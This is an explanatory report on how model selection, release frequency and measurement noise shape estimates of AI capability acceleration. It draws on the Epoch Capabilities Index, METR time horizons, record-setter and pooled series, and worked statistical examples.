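# How the choice of models and the pace of releases affect estimates of AI acceleration

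## What an acceleration estimate is made of

Researchers estimate AI acceleration to find out whether AI is improving faster than it used to. They nearly always give each model a score, plot the scores against the models' release dates, fit a line and look for a place where it gets steeper. One reason to look is that AI may come to automate AI research, which could speed up progress sharply. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed detecting such a speed-up by watching for a bend in the line.

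Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, publishes a scatter plot of this sort, with about 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Epoch fitted its lines only to models that were the best of their kind on the day they came out. The line for older models climbs 6 points a year. The line for "reasoning" models climbs 14 points a year. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and OpenAI first released one in September 2024. On this reading, the pace more than doubled.

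An analyst who uses the same table to follow the typical model instead of the best one would report almost no acceleration. The median score is 104 for models released in 2023, 123 for those released in 2024 and 142 for those released in 2025, a gain of 18 points in the first step and just under 20 in the second. The models of 2026, up to mid-August, have a median of 152, which looks more like a slowdown. Both analysts calculated correctly but reached different results because they chose different data points.

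### Pace, acceleration and jumps

The pace of progress is the slope of the line, in points per year. Acceleration is a change in that slope. The breakpoint is the date at which an analyst lets the slope change, and the slope ratio is the slope after that date divided by the slope before it. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled.

A line can also move up without getting steeper. Epoch's line for reasoning models begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for older models is at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the older pace. Suppose progress had then continued at 6 points a year. Every later model would have arrived roughly nine months ahead of the old schedule, but that lead would never have grown. Someone who mistook the jump for a lasting increase in pace and forecast 14 points a year would be 24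 points too high after three years.

A jump and a change in slope are easy to confuse when there is little data after the break. If a score jumps 5 points and keeps rising at its old pace of 6 points a year, then after one year it is 11 points above its level just before the jump, which looks like a pace of 11 points a year. After five years it is 35 points above that level, an average of 7 a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested fits in which both the level and the slope could change, and found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, required the trend lines before and after the breakpoint to meet there. Such a fit cannot represent a jump, so it counts part of any jump as a change in slope.

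### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scores in Epoch's scatter plot are values of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for a model's general capability. Epoch built it because individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are typically useful for only one to three years, which is too short to measure a long trend. Two weak models can both score near 0% on a hard benchmark, and two strong models can both score near 100% on an easy one, even if one is far better than the other.

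The index joins many benchmarks together. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a discrimination α, which is how sharply it separates models of similar ability. A logistic curve, shaped like an S, connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a discrimination of 0.21, a model needs about 13 extra ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a coding benchmark with a discrimination of 0.08, it needs about 35.

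A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume that ability rises over time.

The equation doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper by Ho and colleagues, the same two models were at 1.81 and 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Neither rate means much alone, but the ratio of two slopes is more useful because it is the same on both scales.

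Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index. In data that Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of a mock version of a high-school mathematics competition and GPT-5 solved 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, they scored 1% and 25%.

The zero on the ECI scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100. The score also does not describe every skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images.

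It is harder to say whether a 10-point step means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI holds that in theory it does, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve, and that other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well but would space the models differently. This matters little for the broad picture, since Lewis notes that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. It matters more for acceleration, which depends on the shape of the trend. Changing the scale's zero or unit leaves a ratio of slopes the same, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can change it.

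Lewis also suggests what could have caused such stretching. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models do best. Part of the 2024 bend may therefore come from the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested the model. The scatter above uses data from 1 September 2026. The current record, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, comes from a later fit, so adding it directly to the older points would mix scores from two fits.

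### The time horizon

The other widely used measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled people to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then has an AI agent (a model equipped with tools) attempt each task six times, and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

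As Lewis points out, this is nearly the same model as the one behind the ECI, except that it uses the logarithm of human working time instead of an estimated difficulty.

GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes measures how hard a task it can handle, not how long it works. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

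Time horizons have doubled repeatedly, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10. On an ordinary scale, the early models would all appear close to zero and the last few would rise steeply. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential, which is a straight line on the logarithmic scale, fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend.

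The slope of that line is a number of doublings per year, and 12 divided by it gives the doubling time in months. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes in August 2025. That is a 26-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings, in 29 months, which makes one doubling every six months or so. (An analyst would fit a line to many models; this is just the arithmetic for two.)

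In this report, "acceleration" means that the doubling time gets shorter. A horizon that doubles every six months adds more minutes each time, but it is not accelerating in this sense because its slope on the logarithmic scale is constant. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, as METR's data suggested may have happened in 2024, the slope ratio is 7/4, or 1.75.

On a logarithmic scale, some kinds of error also have little or no effect on the slope. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, the whole line would shift but its slope would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

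Errors that vary along the scale are a bigger problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models whose ability rose at a steady rate would appear to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements at the top of the scale, above 16 hours, were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

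The two measures track each other. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, the time horizon doubles about every four months if the ECI rises 14 points a year, and every ten months if it rises 6.

### Six models, two answers

A made-up example shows how the choice of models enters the calculation. Six models come out over two years:

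| Model | Month of release | Score | Sets a record? | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | Yes | 100 |
| B | 6 | 94 | No | 100 |
| C | 12 | 106 | Yes | 106 |
| D | 18 | 112 | Yes | 112 |
| E | 24 | 118 | Yes | 118 |
| F | 24 | 107 | No | 118 |

The last column is the running maximum, so it never falls. A, C, D and E are the record-setters. B and F are ordinary releases; F might be a cheaper version of E released the same day. A pooled series includes all six models.

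The record-setters climb 6 points in the first year and 12 in the second, so a breakpoint at month 12 gives a slope ratio of 2.

If the analyst instead fits one line to all the models up to month 12 and another to all those from month 12 on, with C in both groups, each line has a slope of exactly 6 points a year. The ratio of the slopes is 1, and the second line starts 4 points higher than the first one ends, so the analyst who found a doubling of pace now finds a one-off jump and no acceleration. This difference is entirely due to F. When F is left out, the two separate pooled lines again give a ratio of 2. If the pooled lines include F but have to meet at month 12, the slopes are 7.6 and 9.0, a ratio of about 1.2.

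Which models should count depends on what someone wants to know, because the best system in existence and the typical system on sale can improve at different rates.

The frequency of releases can affect an estimate even when an analyst counts only record-setting models. If D's maker had not released it, the running maximum would have stayed at 106 for a year and then risen to 118, although the laboratories' underlying capability would have been the same. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, so it also ran its tests on a series that joins successive records with sloping lines instead of flat steps. Laboratories have been releasing models more often, and that alone could account for some of the measured acceleration.

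## Choosing which models enter the trend

When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in April 2026, it arranged each set of scores in four ways and ran its tests on every version. Its broad conclusions held for all four, but the series measure different things, and their slopes can differ considerably.

Epoch AI's default series contains only record-setters, the models that scored higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI kept 17 of 149 models for the analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024. The named-releases series contains mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, and includes them even if a rival has already beaten them. The daily maximum series lists the best score so far on every day, so a record that stands for six weeks fills 42 rows. The daily interpolated series also has a row for every day, but it draws a straight line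 from each record to the next.

A pooled series, which Epoch did not use, includes every model with a score. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, uses this approach, regressing the scores of eight models on their release dates. At the easiest level, it finds gains of 34 points a year in procurement, 27 in scheduling and 17 in pricing. Release date explains only 14% to 37% of the variation in scores, because models of similar age perform very differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead fits a curve to the running maximum on each benchmark, so models below the record don't affect it.

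### Nine models from late 2025

Epoch's table of September 2026 lists nine models released between 7 October and 11 December 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI | Record-setter | Named release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October | 150.3 | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 15 October | 143.0 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November | 146.1 | No | No |
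| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 November | 149.6 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 153.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November | 150.0 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December | 146.5 | No | No |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December | 153.3 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December | 155.1 | Yes | No |

GPT-5.2 also beat Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2 Pro came out the same day with a higher score and took the record. The last column treats OpenAI's Pro versions and Anthropic's small Haiku model as minor variants. Another analyst could reasonably keep Haiku 4.5, which has its own number.

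Fitting a straight line to each series gives five slopes:

| Series | Data points | Points gained per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 3 | 2.2 |
| Named releases | 4 | 2.8 |
| Daily maximum | 66 | 1.8 |
| Daily interpolated | 66 | 2.2 |
| Pooled | 9 | 2.9 |

Nine weeks is far too short to estimate the pace of AI progress, but long enough to show how each series works. The daily maximum stays at GPT-5 Pro's score for 42 days, at Gemini 3 Pro's for 23, and at GPT-5.2 Pro's for only one. The slope is low because that last record hardly affects the trend line. It would count for more if the series continued through December.

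The interpolated series is higher than the daily maximum between records. On 28 October, halfway between the first two records, the daily maximum is 150.3 and the interpolated value is 151.7. But nobody could have calculated 151.7 on that day, because it depends on the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three weeks later. Each value between records depends on the next record, so the interpolated series has to stop at the latest one. In the September table it would end on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, while the daily maximum would continue as a flat line into August.

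Both daily series have 66 rows but are based on only three models. Treating the rows as 66 independent measurements would make the slope seem far more certain than it is. Epoch allowed for this in its stability checks by removing blocks of 10% of the days from the daily series, whereas it removed single models from the release-based series.

Values for the named releases can fall as well as rise, and here they fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5. The pooled slope is the steepest of the five because of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model that happened to come out near the start of the period and so pulls down the left end of the line. Without it, the pooled slope drops from 2.9 to 1.7 and becomes the flattest of the five.

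### What a pooled series mixes together

Over a longer period, one small model affects the trend less, but the mix of models can change. Epoch's table includes several kinds of release that are poor indicators of the best AI available at the time.

Many are small models, such as StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B from April 2023, which scored 54 when GPT-4 was at 126. Some are the cheap tiers of a larger family. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 at 150, GPT-5 mini at 146 and GPT-5 nano at 141. Others come from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these tend to lag behind the leading models. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December 2025, about the same score as OpenAI's o4-mini in April. Others are new versions of old models, which are not always better. The GPT-3.5 Turbo of January 2024 scored 114, four points below the version from November 2023. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash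 appears four times between April and September 2025, with scores of 140.8, 142.3, 140.5 and 143.4.

The effect of a changing mix is easy to work out. Suppose small models score d points below large ones, and make up a share s of releases. The average score is then

average = (score of large models) − s × d

Suppose small models score d points lower than the rest, and both kinds improve by g points a year. The average score then rises each year by g plus d times the fall in the share of small models. Take g = 10 and d = 20. If the share of small models falls from 50% to 25% in the first year and then stays there, the average rises by 15 points in the first year and 10 in the second. This looks like a slowdown, although both kinds of model improved at a steady rate. If the share had fallen in the second year instead, the average would have risen by 10 points and then 15, which would have looked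 like an acceleration.

### The typical release and the best one

Epoch's table shows a large shift of this kind. Of its 50 models from 2023, 27 have 15 billion parameters or fewer. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) In 2024, 23 of the 62 models were that small. None of the 60 models from 2025 has a disclosed size in that range.

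| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all releases | 104.4 | 122.5 | 142.1 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Median without the small models | 113.6 | 127.4 | 142.1 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Best score at year's end | 126.2 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 16.5 | 12.4 |

Typical models seem to catch up with the best mainly because small models dropped out of the table. The gap between the two, taken from the first and last rows, was 22 points in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Without the small models it hardly changed, at 13, 15 and 13 points. Small models also account for about a quarter of the median's growth in each step.

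The correction is rough because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their mini, Flash and Haiku models. These models stay in the count, though some of them may be small too.

Small models have dropped out of the table, although developers still release them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested about 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Epoch's index currently covers 264 models of all kinds. Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023 and those with fewer than four benchmark scores, and it focuses particularly on models that might plausibly be at the frontier. A small model from 2025 that few people tested therefore has little chance of being included. As a result, the table's median is the median of models that attracted enough testing, rather than of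 all models released.

Even without the small models, the median gains slightly more in the second step than in the first, while the best score gains a quarter less. Reasoning models explain most of this difference. The best score rose from 126.2 to 130.0 in the first half of 2024, and reasoning models then raised it to 142.7 between September and December, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1. Most of the jump therefore falls in the first step. But only three of the 62 models from 2024 were reasoning models, so they had little effect on the median until 2025, when other developers had adopted the method.

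Yearly figures also hide the acceleration that Epoch found at the frontier. No model in the table beat GPT-4 between its release in March 2023 and the end of that year. The comparison of year-end scores starts after this flat period, so the jump that followed falls entirely in 2024, and the fairly rapid progress of 2025 looks like a slowdown next to it.

### Pro versions and cheap tiers

Even an analyst who tracks only frontier models has to decide what counts as a separate model. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. Twelve days later it released GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version that scored 143.6. The 18-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than a year of progress at the frontier.

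Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch's table are OpenAI Pro versions, which spend more computing power on each answer. (Google also uses the word "Pro", but for its main models.) A rule that admits only mainline releases may drop all five. The advantage of a Pro version over the ordinary model has grown:

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
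| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Some of the slope of the reasoning frontier therefore comes from the growing benefit of spending more on each answer. Without the Pro versions, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 set records of their own, and the slope falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. The slope for the older models is 6.4 points a year, so the ratio between the two falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Pro versions make up more than a third of the record-setters, but removing them changes little because the ordinary versions score nearly as high.

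Whether to remove them depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what AI can do at any price should keep them. A measure of progress on an ordinary subscription or a fixed budget should exclude them, along with the extra computing that some ordinary models can use at their highest settings. Epoch's index includes that extra computing because, if a model has several effort settings, Epoch takes its highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a set of charts from a company that tests AI models, similarly plots each model at its best effort setting and adds a line for the highest score to date.

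These rules make the count of models depend partly on marketing. Epoch combines settings only when they share a model name and release date. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 Pro as a setting of GPT-5.5, the table would have one entry instead of two. The frontier would be about the same, but the pooled series would have one fewer high score.

Cheap model tiers cause fewer problems for a frontier trend because most of them never set a record. But o1-mini was the first record-setter among the reasoning models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash twice set the record among older models. A rule excluding all small variants would remove these too.

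Whether a model sets a record also depends on the measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Astra would therefore enter a series of general record-setters but not one for software engineering.

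### One frontier or two

Epoch bases its two lines on separate lists of record-setting models, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. All 13 models on the reasoning list were the best of any kind when they came out, but only five of the ten on the non-reasoning list were. For example, GPT-4.5 set the non-reasoning record in February 2025 with a score of 137.6, two months after o1 had reached 142.7.

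The five models that were never best overall strongly affect the result. With them, the older line climbs 6.4 points a year. Without them, it includes only the overall record-setters (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, two later versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and climbs 2.3 points a year. This raises the slope ratio from 2.2 to about 6.

A ratio of 6 is not a credible estimate of how much AI progress sped up, because starting the series with GPT-4 makes the older trend look slow. GPT-4 kept its record for almost a year, and the other four models all came out within four months of each other, so the slope of 2.3 mostly measures how long GPT-4's record lasted. Epoch's earlier analysis, which went back to December 2021 and so included the rise up to GPT-4, found 8.3 points a year before April 2024.

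Two frontiers make sense for comparing two methods of building AI, because the older method kept improving after reasoning models had overtaken it. They are less suitable for testing whether the best available system is improving faster, for which the records should come from a single list.

Using two lists also requires sorting the models. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This misclassifies GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 models, but they set no records, so they don't affect the reasoning line. The rule also leaves Moonshot's Kimi K2 out of the older line, although the July 2025 version answered without a long reasoning phase (the Thinking version followed in November). It scored 140.6, three points above GPT-4.5, and adding it as an eleventh record-setter raises the older pace from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year. The sorting would matter more in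 a pooled comparison of the two groups, because every misclassified model would affect the result.

### Between the median and the maximum

Some researchers follow the top few percent of models, which excludes the many weak models without relying on a single best one. Zhang and colleagues did this with several thousand open-weight models. To estimate what score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of computing power for training, they drew a curve that about 98% of models fall below.

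The method is called quantile regression. An ordinary fitted line penalises a model above the line as much as one the same distance below it. Quantile regression uses unequal penalties. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

penalty = max(τ × r, (τ − 1) × r)

where τ is the chosen quantile. With τ = 0.98, a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total and a model one point below adds 0.02. Since misses above cost 49 times as much, the curve moves up until only about 2% of the models remain above it.

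Zhang and colleagues use a quantile rather than the best score because the highest of many scores tends to rise as more models enter the comparison, even if models in general are no better. A quantile doesn't have this tendency and is also less sensitive to outliers. One small model in their data, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. A running maximum would have recorded 83% as the state of the art for models of that size.

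They also tested their curves by fitting them to one period and counting how many models from the next period scored above them. On four of six benchmarks, the share above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The main exception was mathematics, where more of the newer models beat the old curve than intended, so the frontier had moved.

Epoch's table is too small to use the 98th percentile. With 60 models a year, the top 2% is about one model, so the result is nearly the same as the maximum. The 90th percentile is more practical. For the three years it is 118.2, 132.5 and 150.0, with gains of 14.3 and 17.4 points. The second gain is 1.2 times the first, which is a modest acceleration, while the best score shows a slowdown and the median shows almost no change.

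A changing mix of models affects a high quantile too. The many small models of 2023 lower the 90th percentile, just as they lower the median. Without them, its gains are 13.7 and 15.5 points, and the factor falls to 1.1.

A study can also combine the two approaches. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), which covers many kinds of technology products, takes the 99th percentile of each year and then the running maximum of those values. The resulting series never falls, but a single unusual product is less likely to set a record, at least in years with many products. The study requires at least 40 products a year and eight years of data. Epoch's table has enough models per year but covers less than four years.

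*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits its forecasting curves to many models, including weak ones, but measures the forecasting error only on frontier models. This uses the information in ordinary releases while still testing the method on the models it is meant to forecast.

### Matching the series to the question

The frontier is the right thing to measure for questions about the most capable system that people can use, which include most questions about new risks. Record-setters are the simplest choice, though they favour models with lucky test scores. The daily maximum suits questions about how long a given level of capability has been available. Daily interpolation gives a better estimate of what happened between releases if progress was roughly steady. Named releases show how the three companies' main products improved, including those that were less capable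 than a competitor's model when they came out. None of these methods can show what a laboratory has built but not released.

A pooled series counts every release once, so a model with millions of users has the same weight as one that hardly anyone tried. Although such a series seems the natural choice for tracking ordinary users' experience, measuring what people typically get would require weighting the models by use and scoring them at the settings people choose.

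Comparing similar models is often more informative. Anthropic's Haiku models, its small and cheap tier, scored 117.5 in March 2024, 127.4 in October 2024 and 143.0 in October 2025. They gained 15.8 points a year in the first interval and 15.9 in the second, with no sign of acceleration. Three scores with wide margins of error are limited evidence, and a tier may keep its name while its size and price change. But the comparison at least avoids the shifting mix of models that distorts the pooled median.

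Models can also be chosen by size. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that a very good open-weight model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of their data. On a hard mathematics benchmark, that score rose from 3% to 94%. On a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

Economists who measure prices have a similar problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of tracking what AI companies charge. Following each model's own price from month to month gives a fall of about 7% a year. Comparing prices at equal capability gives about 40%, because most of the change comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. Half of the total fall occurred in two months, when strong, cheap models came out. A model's capability generally stays the same after release, so measuring capability by following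 individual models would show no progress. All measured progress comes from new models, so the rule for admitting them strongly affects the result.

An estimate of how fast open-weight developers follow the leaders should treat the two groups separately and compare their frontiers. The result also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index in October, replacing several benchmarks and moving most of the weight to private test material, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to known benchmarks. If so, public tests would make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

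## Noise and records in a running maximum

A running maximum looks smooth partly because it leaves out every release that scored lower than its predecessor. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 in June 2023, three months after the original. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the original scores 126.2 and the June version 121.9. This 4.3-point drop equals about eight months of progress at the pace of the older trend line, but it doesn't appear in the running maximum.

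In the same table, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 in November 2025, slightly less than GPT-5's 150.0 from August. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta came out two months after Grok 4.20 and scored 2.9 points lower. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June, and only the March version set a record.

Leaving out the weaker versions is correct if the aim is to measure the best available system and the older, stronger version is still on sale. But the smoothness of the remaining points is then poor evidence that progress is regular. The Epoch AI analysis that dated the acceleration to April 2024 fitted a bent line that accounted for 96.5% of the variation among 17 record scores. Record scores are easier to fit well because each one has to be higher than the one before.

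Some apparent declines may not be real. GPT-5.1's 90% interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8, so the model could be slightly better than GPT-5, and in the December 2025 table it was ahead by a quarter of a point. The intervals of the two GPT-4 versions also overlap. The June version may have been worse, or the March version's score may be too high. Only the March score affects the running maximum, and an error in it would have distorted the maximum for almost a year.

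### Lucky scores

A measured score is a model's ability plus some error. A model is more likely to reach the frontier when the error raises its score, and that score then stands until a later model beats it. Record scores are therefore too high on average, even if scores across all models are right on average.

The size of this bias is easiest to see with two models of the same ability. Suppose the tests measure each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, so the bias is half the expected gap:

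bias = ½ × 2s/√π ≈ 0.56s

With more models, the best score is further above the truth. The last column uses an error of 1.8 points:

| Equally able models | Bias of the best score | In ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.8 |

The figure of 1.8 comes from the intervals in the September table. A 90% interval covers about 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is 5.9 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Claude Opus 5's interval also gives 1.8, and Claude Fable 5's gives 2.0.

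A constant bias would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope changes only while the bias is growing, for example because more models are close contenders for first place. If the number of close contenders rose from 2 to 10 over two years, the best score would gain about 1.8 points from luck alone, or 0.9 points a year. This one-time gain would stop affecting the slope when the number of contenders stopped growing.

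The slopes of the two trend lines differ by about 8 points a year, so even this large increase in competition would explain only about a ninth of the difference. For it to explain the whole difference over the 21 months of the reasoning line, the error s would have to be about 14 points instead of 1.8.

Even 0.9 points a year is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that all the contenders are equally able. A large group of models a few points behind the leader adds little bias. For example, if the second of two models is really 1.8 points worse than the first, the bias of the higher score falls from 1.0 to about 0.4 points. If it is 3.6 points worse, the bias is only 0.1 points.

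The number of models within 4 points of the top score, including the leader, also didn't rise steadily. In the September table, it fell from ten at the end of August 2024, just before the first reasoning models, to only o1 at the end of that year. It then rose to four a year later and seven by mid-August 2026. This later rise fits Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes a shrinking gap between the top models. The older models also have wider intervals, so luck may have raised the last scores before the break more than those just after it, which would have hidden some of the acceleration.

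Errors that several models have in common shrink the bias further. If the index puts two rivals too high by the same amount, the error doesn't help either of them to win. Only the part of the error that is specific to each model matters:

bias = (factor for the number of models) × s × √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the error variance that the models have in common. If ρ is one half, going from 2 to 10 contenders adds 1.2 points instead of 1.8, or 0.6 points a year.

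The way Epoch AI sets its scale suggests that the shared part of the error is large. Epoch AI explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because the scale fixes their scores, and that every other interval describes a position relative to those two. An error in the distance between the two anchors would stretch or compress the scores of all the models above GPT-5 together. The intervals do widen with distance from GPT-5, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

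An older version of the index shows the same thing. In the table that Epoch AI used in mid-2026 to study how long models stay on top, GPT-5 had its own interval, from 147.3 to 156.3. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval was then 11.9 points wide, twice its width in September. Much of the earlier width probably came from uncertainty about the scale, which doesn't affect which model is ahead.

### How many records chance would produce

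Noise can also create records when there is no progress at all. Suppose n models come out one after another and their scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The first is a record by definition. The second has a one in two chance of beating it. After k models, each is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest one is the best is 1/k. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

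expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 10 models the sum is 2.9, and for 100 it is 5.2. Doubling the number of models adds only about 0.7 records. The result holds for any continuous distribution of scores. It depends only on the order of the scores, so Lewis's objection that the ECI scale may be stretched in places doesn't affect it.

Epoch counted 17 new leaders after GPT-4 by June 2026, in an index of 168 models. Including GPT-4, that makes 18 records. If the scores had come in random order, 168 models would have produced 5.7 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, and it would have taken roughly 37 million models to average 18.

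The September table allows the same comparison year by year, continuing the count from the 50 models of 2023:

| Year | Models | Records | Expected without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 60 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 4 | 0.3 |

The real excess is larger than it appears from these numbers, because the theorem assumes that every model is equally likely to set a record. Many of the models in the table are small or cheap and had almost no chance of setting one.

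In 2023, by contrast, only Meta's LLaMA-65B in February and GPT-4 in March set records, though chance alone would have produced an average of 4.5 among 50 models. GPT-4 came early and was far ahead, and most of the models that followed were small.

Between February and June 2024, four models in a row set records by margins of 0.3 to 1.2 points, ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. The scores of these four models and GPT-4 span 3.8 points. With errors of 2 points, which were typical of that period, the scores of five equally able models would span 4.7 points on average. The size of the rise therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally good.

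The order of the scores is better evidence. Seven models released by 20 June 2024 scored above 125.9, and five of them set a record. If all seven had been equally able, the chance of five or more records would have been about 4%. This is a small test, with a cut-off chosen after looking at the data, but it suggests that at least part of the rise was real.

The number of records is a poor measure of acceleration, because a record set by 0.3 points counts as much as one set by 6.6. Epoch notes that its analysis has no significance threshold and treats any increase as a new lead. In the September table, eight of the 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 are smaller than 1.8 points, and together they contribute 6.5 of the 36.3 points gained. The two largest steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, contribute 12.7 points.

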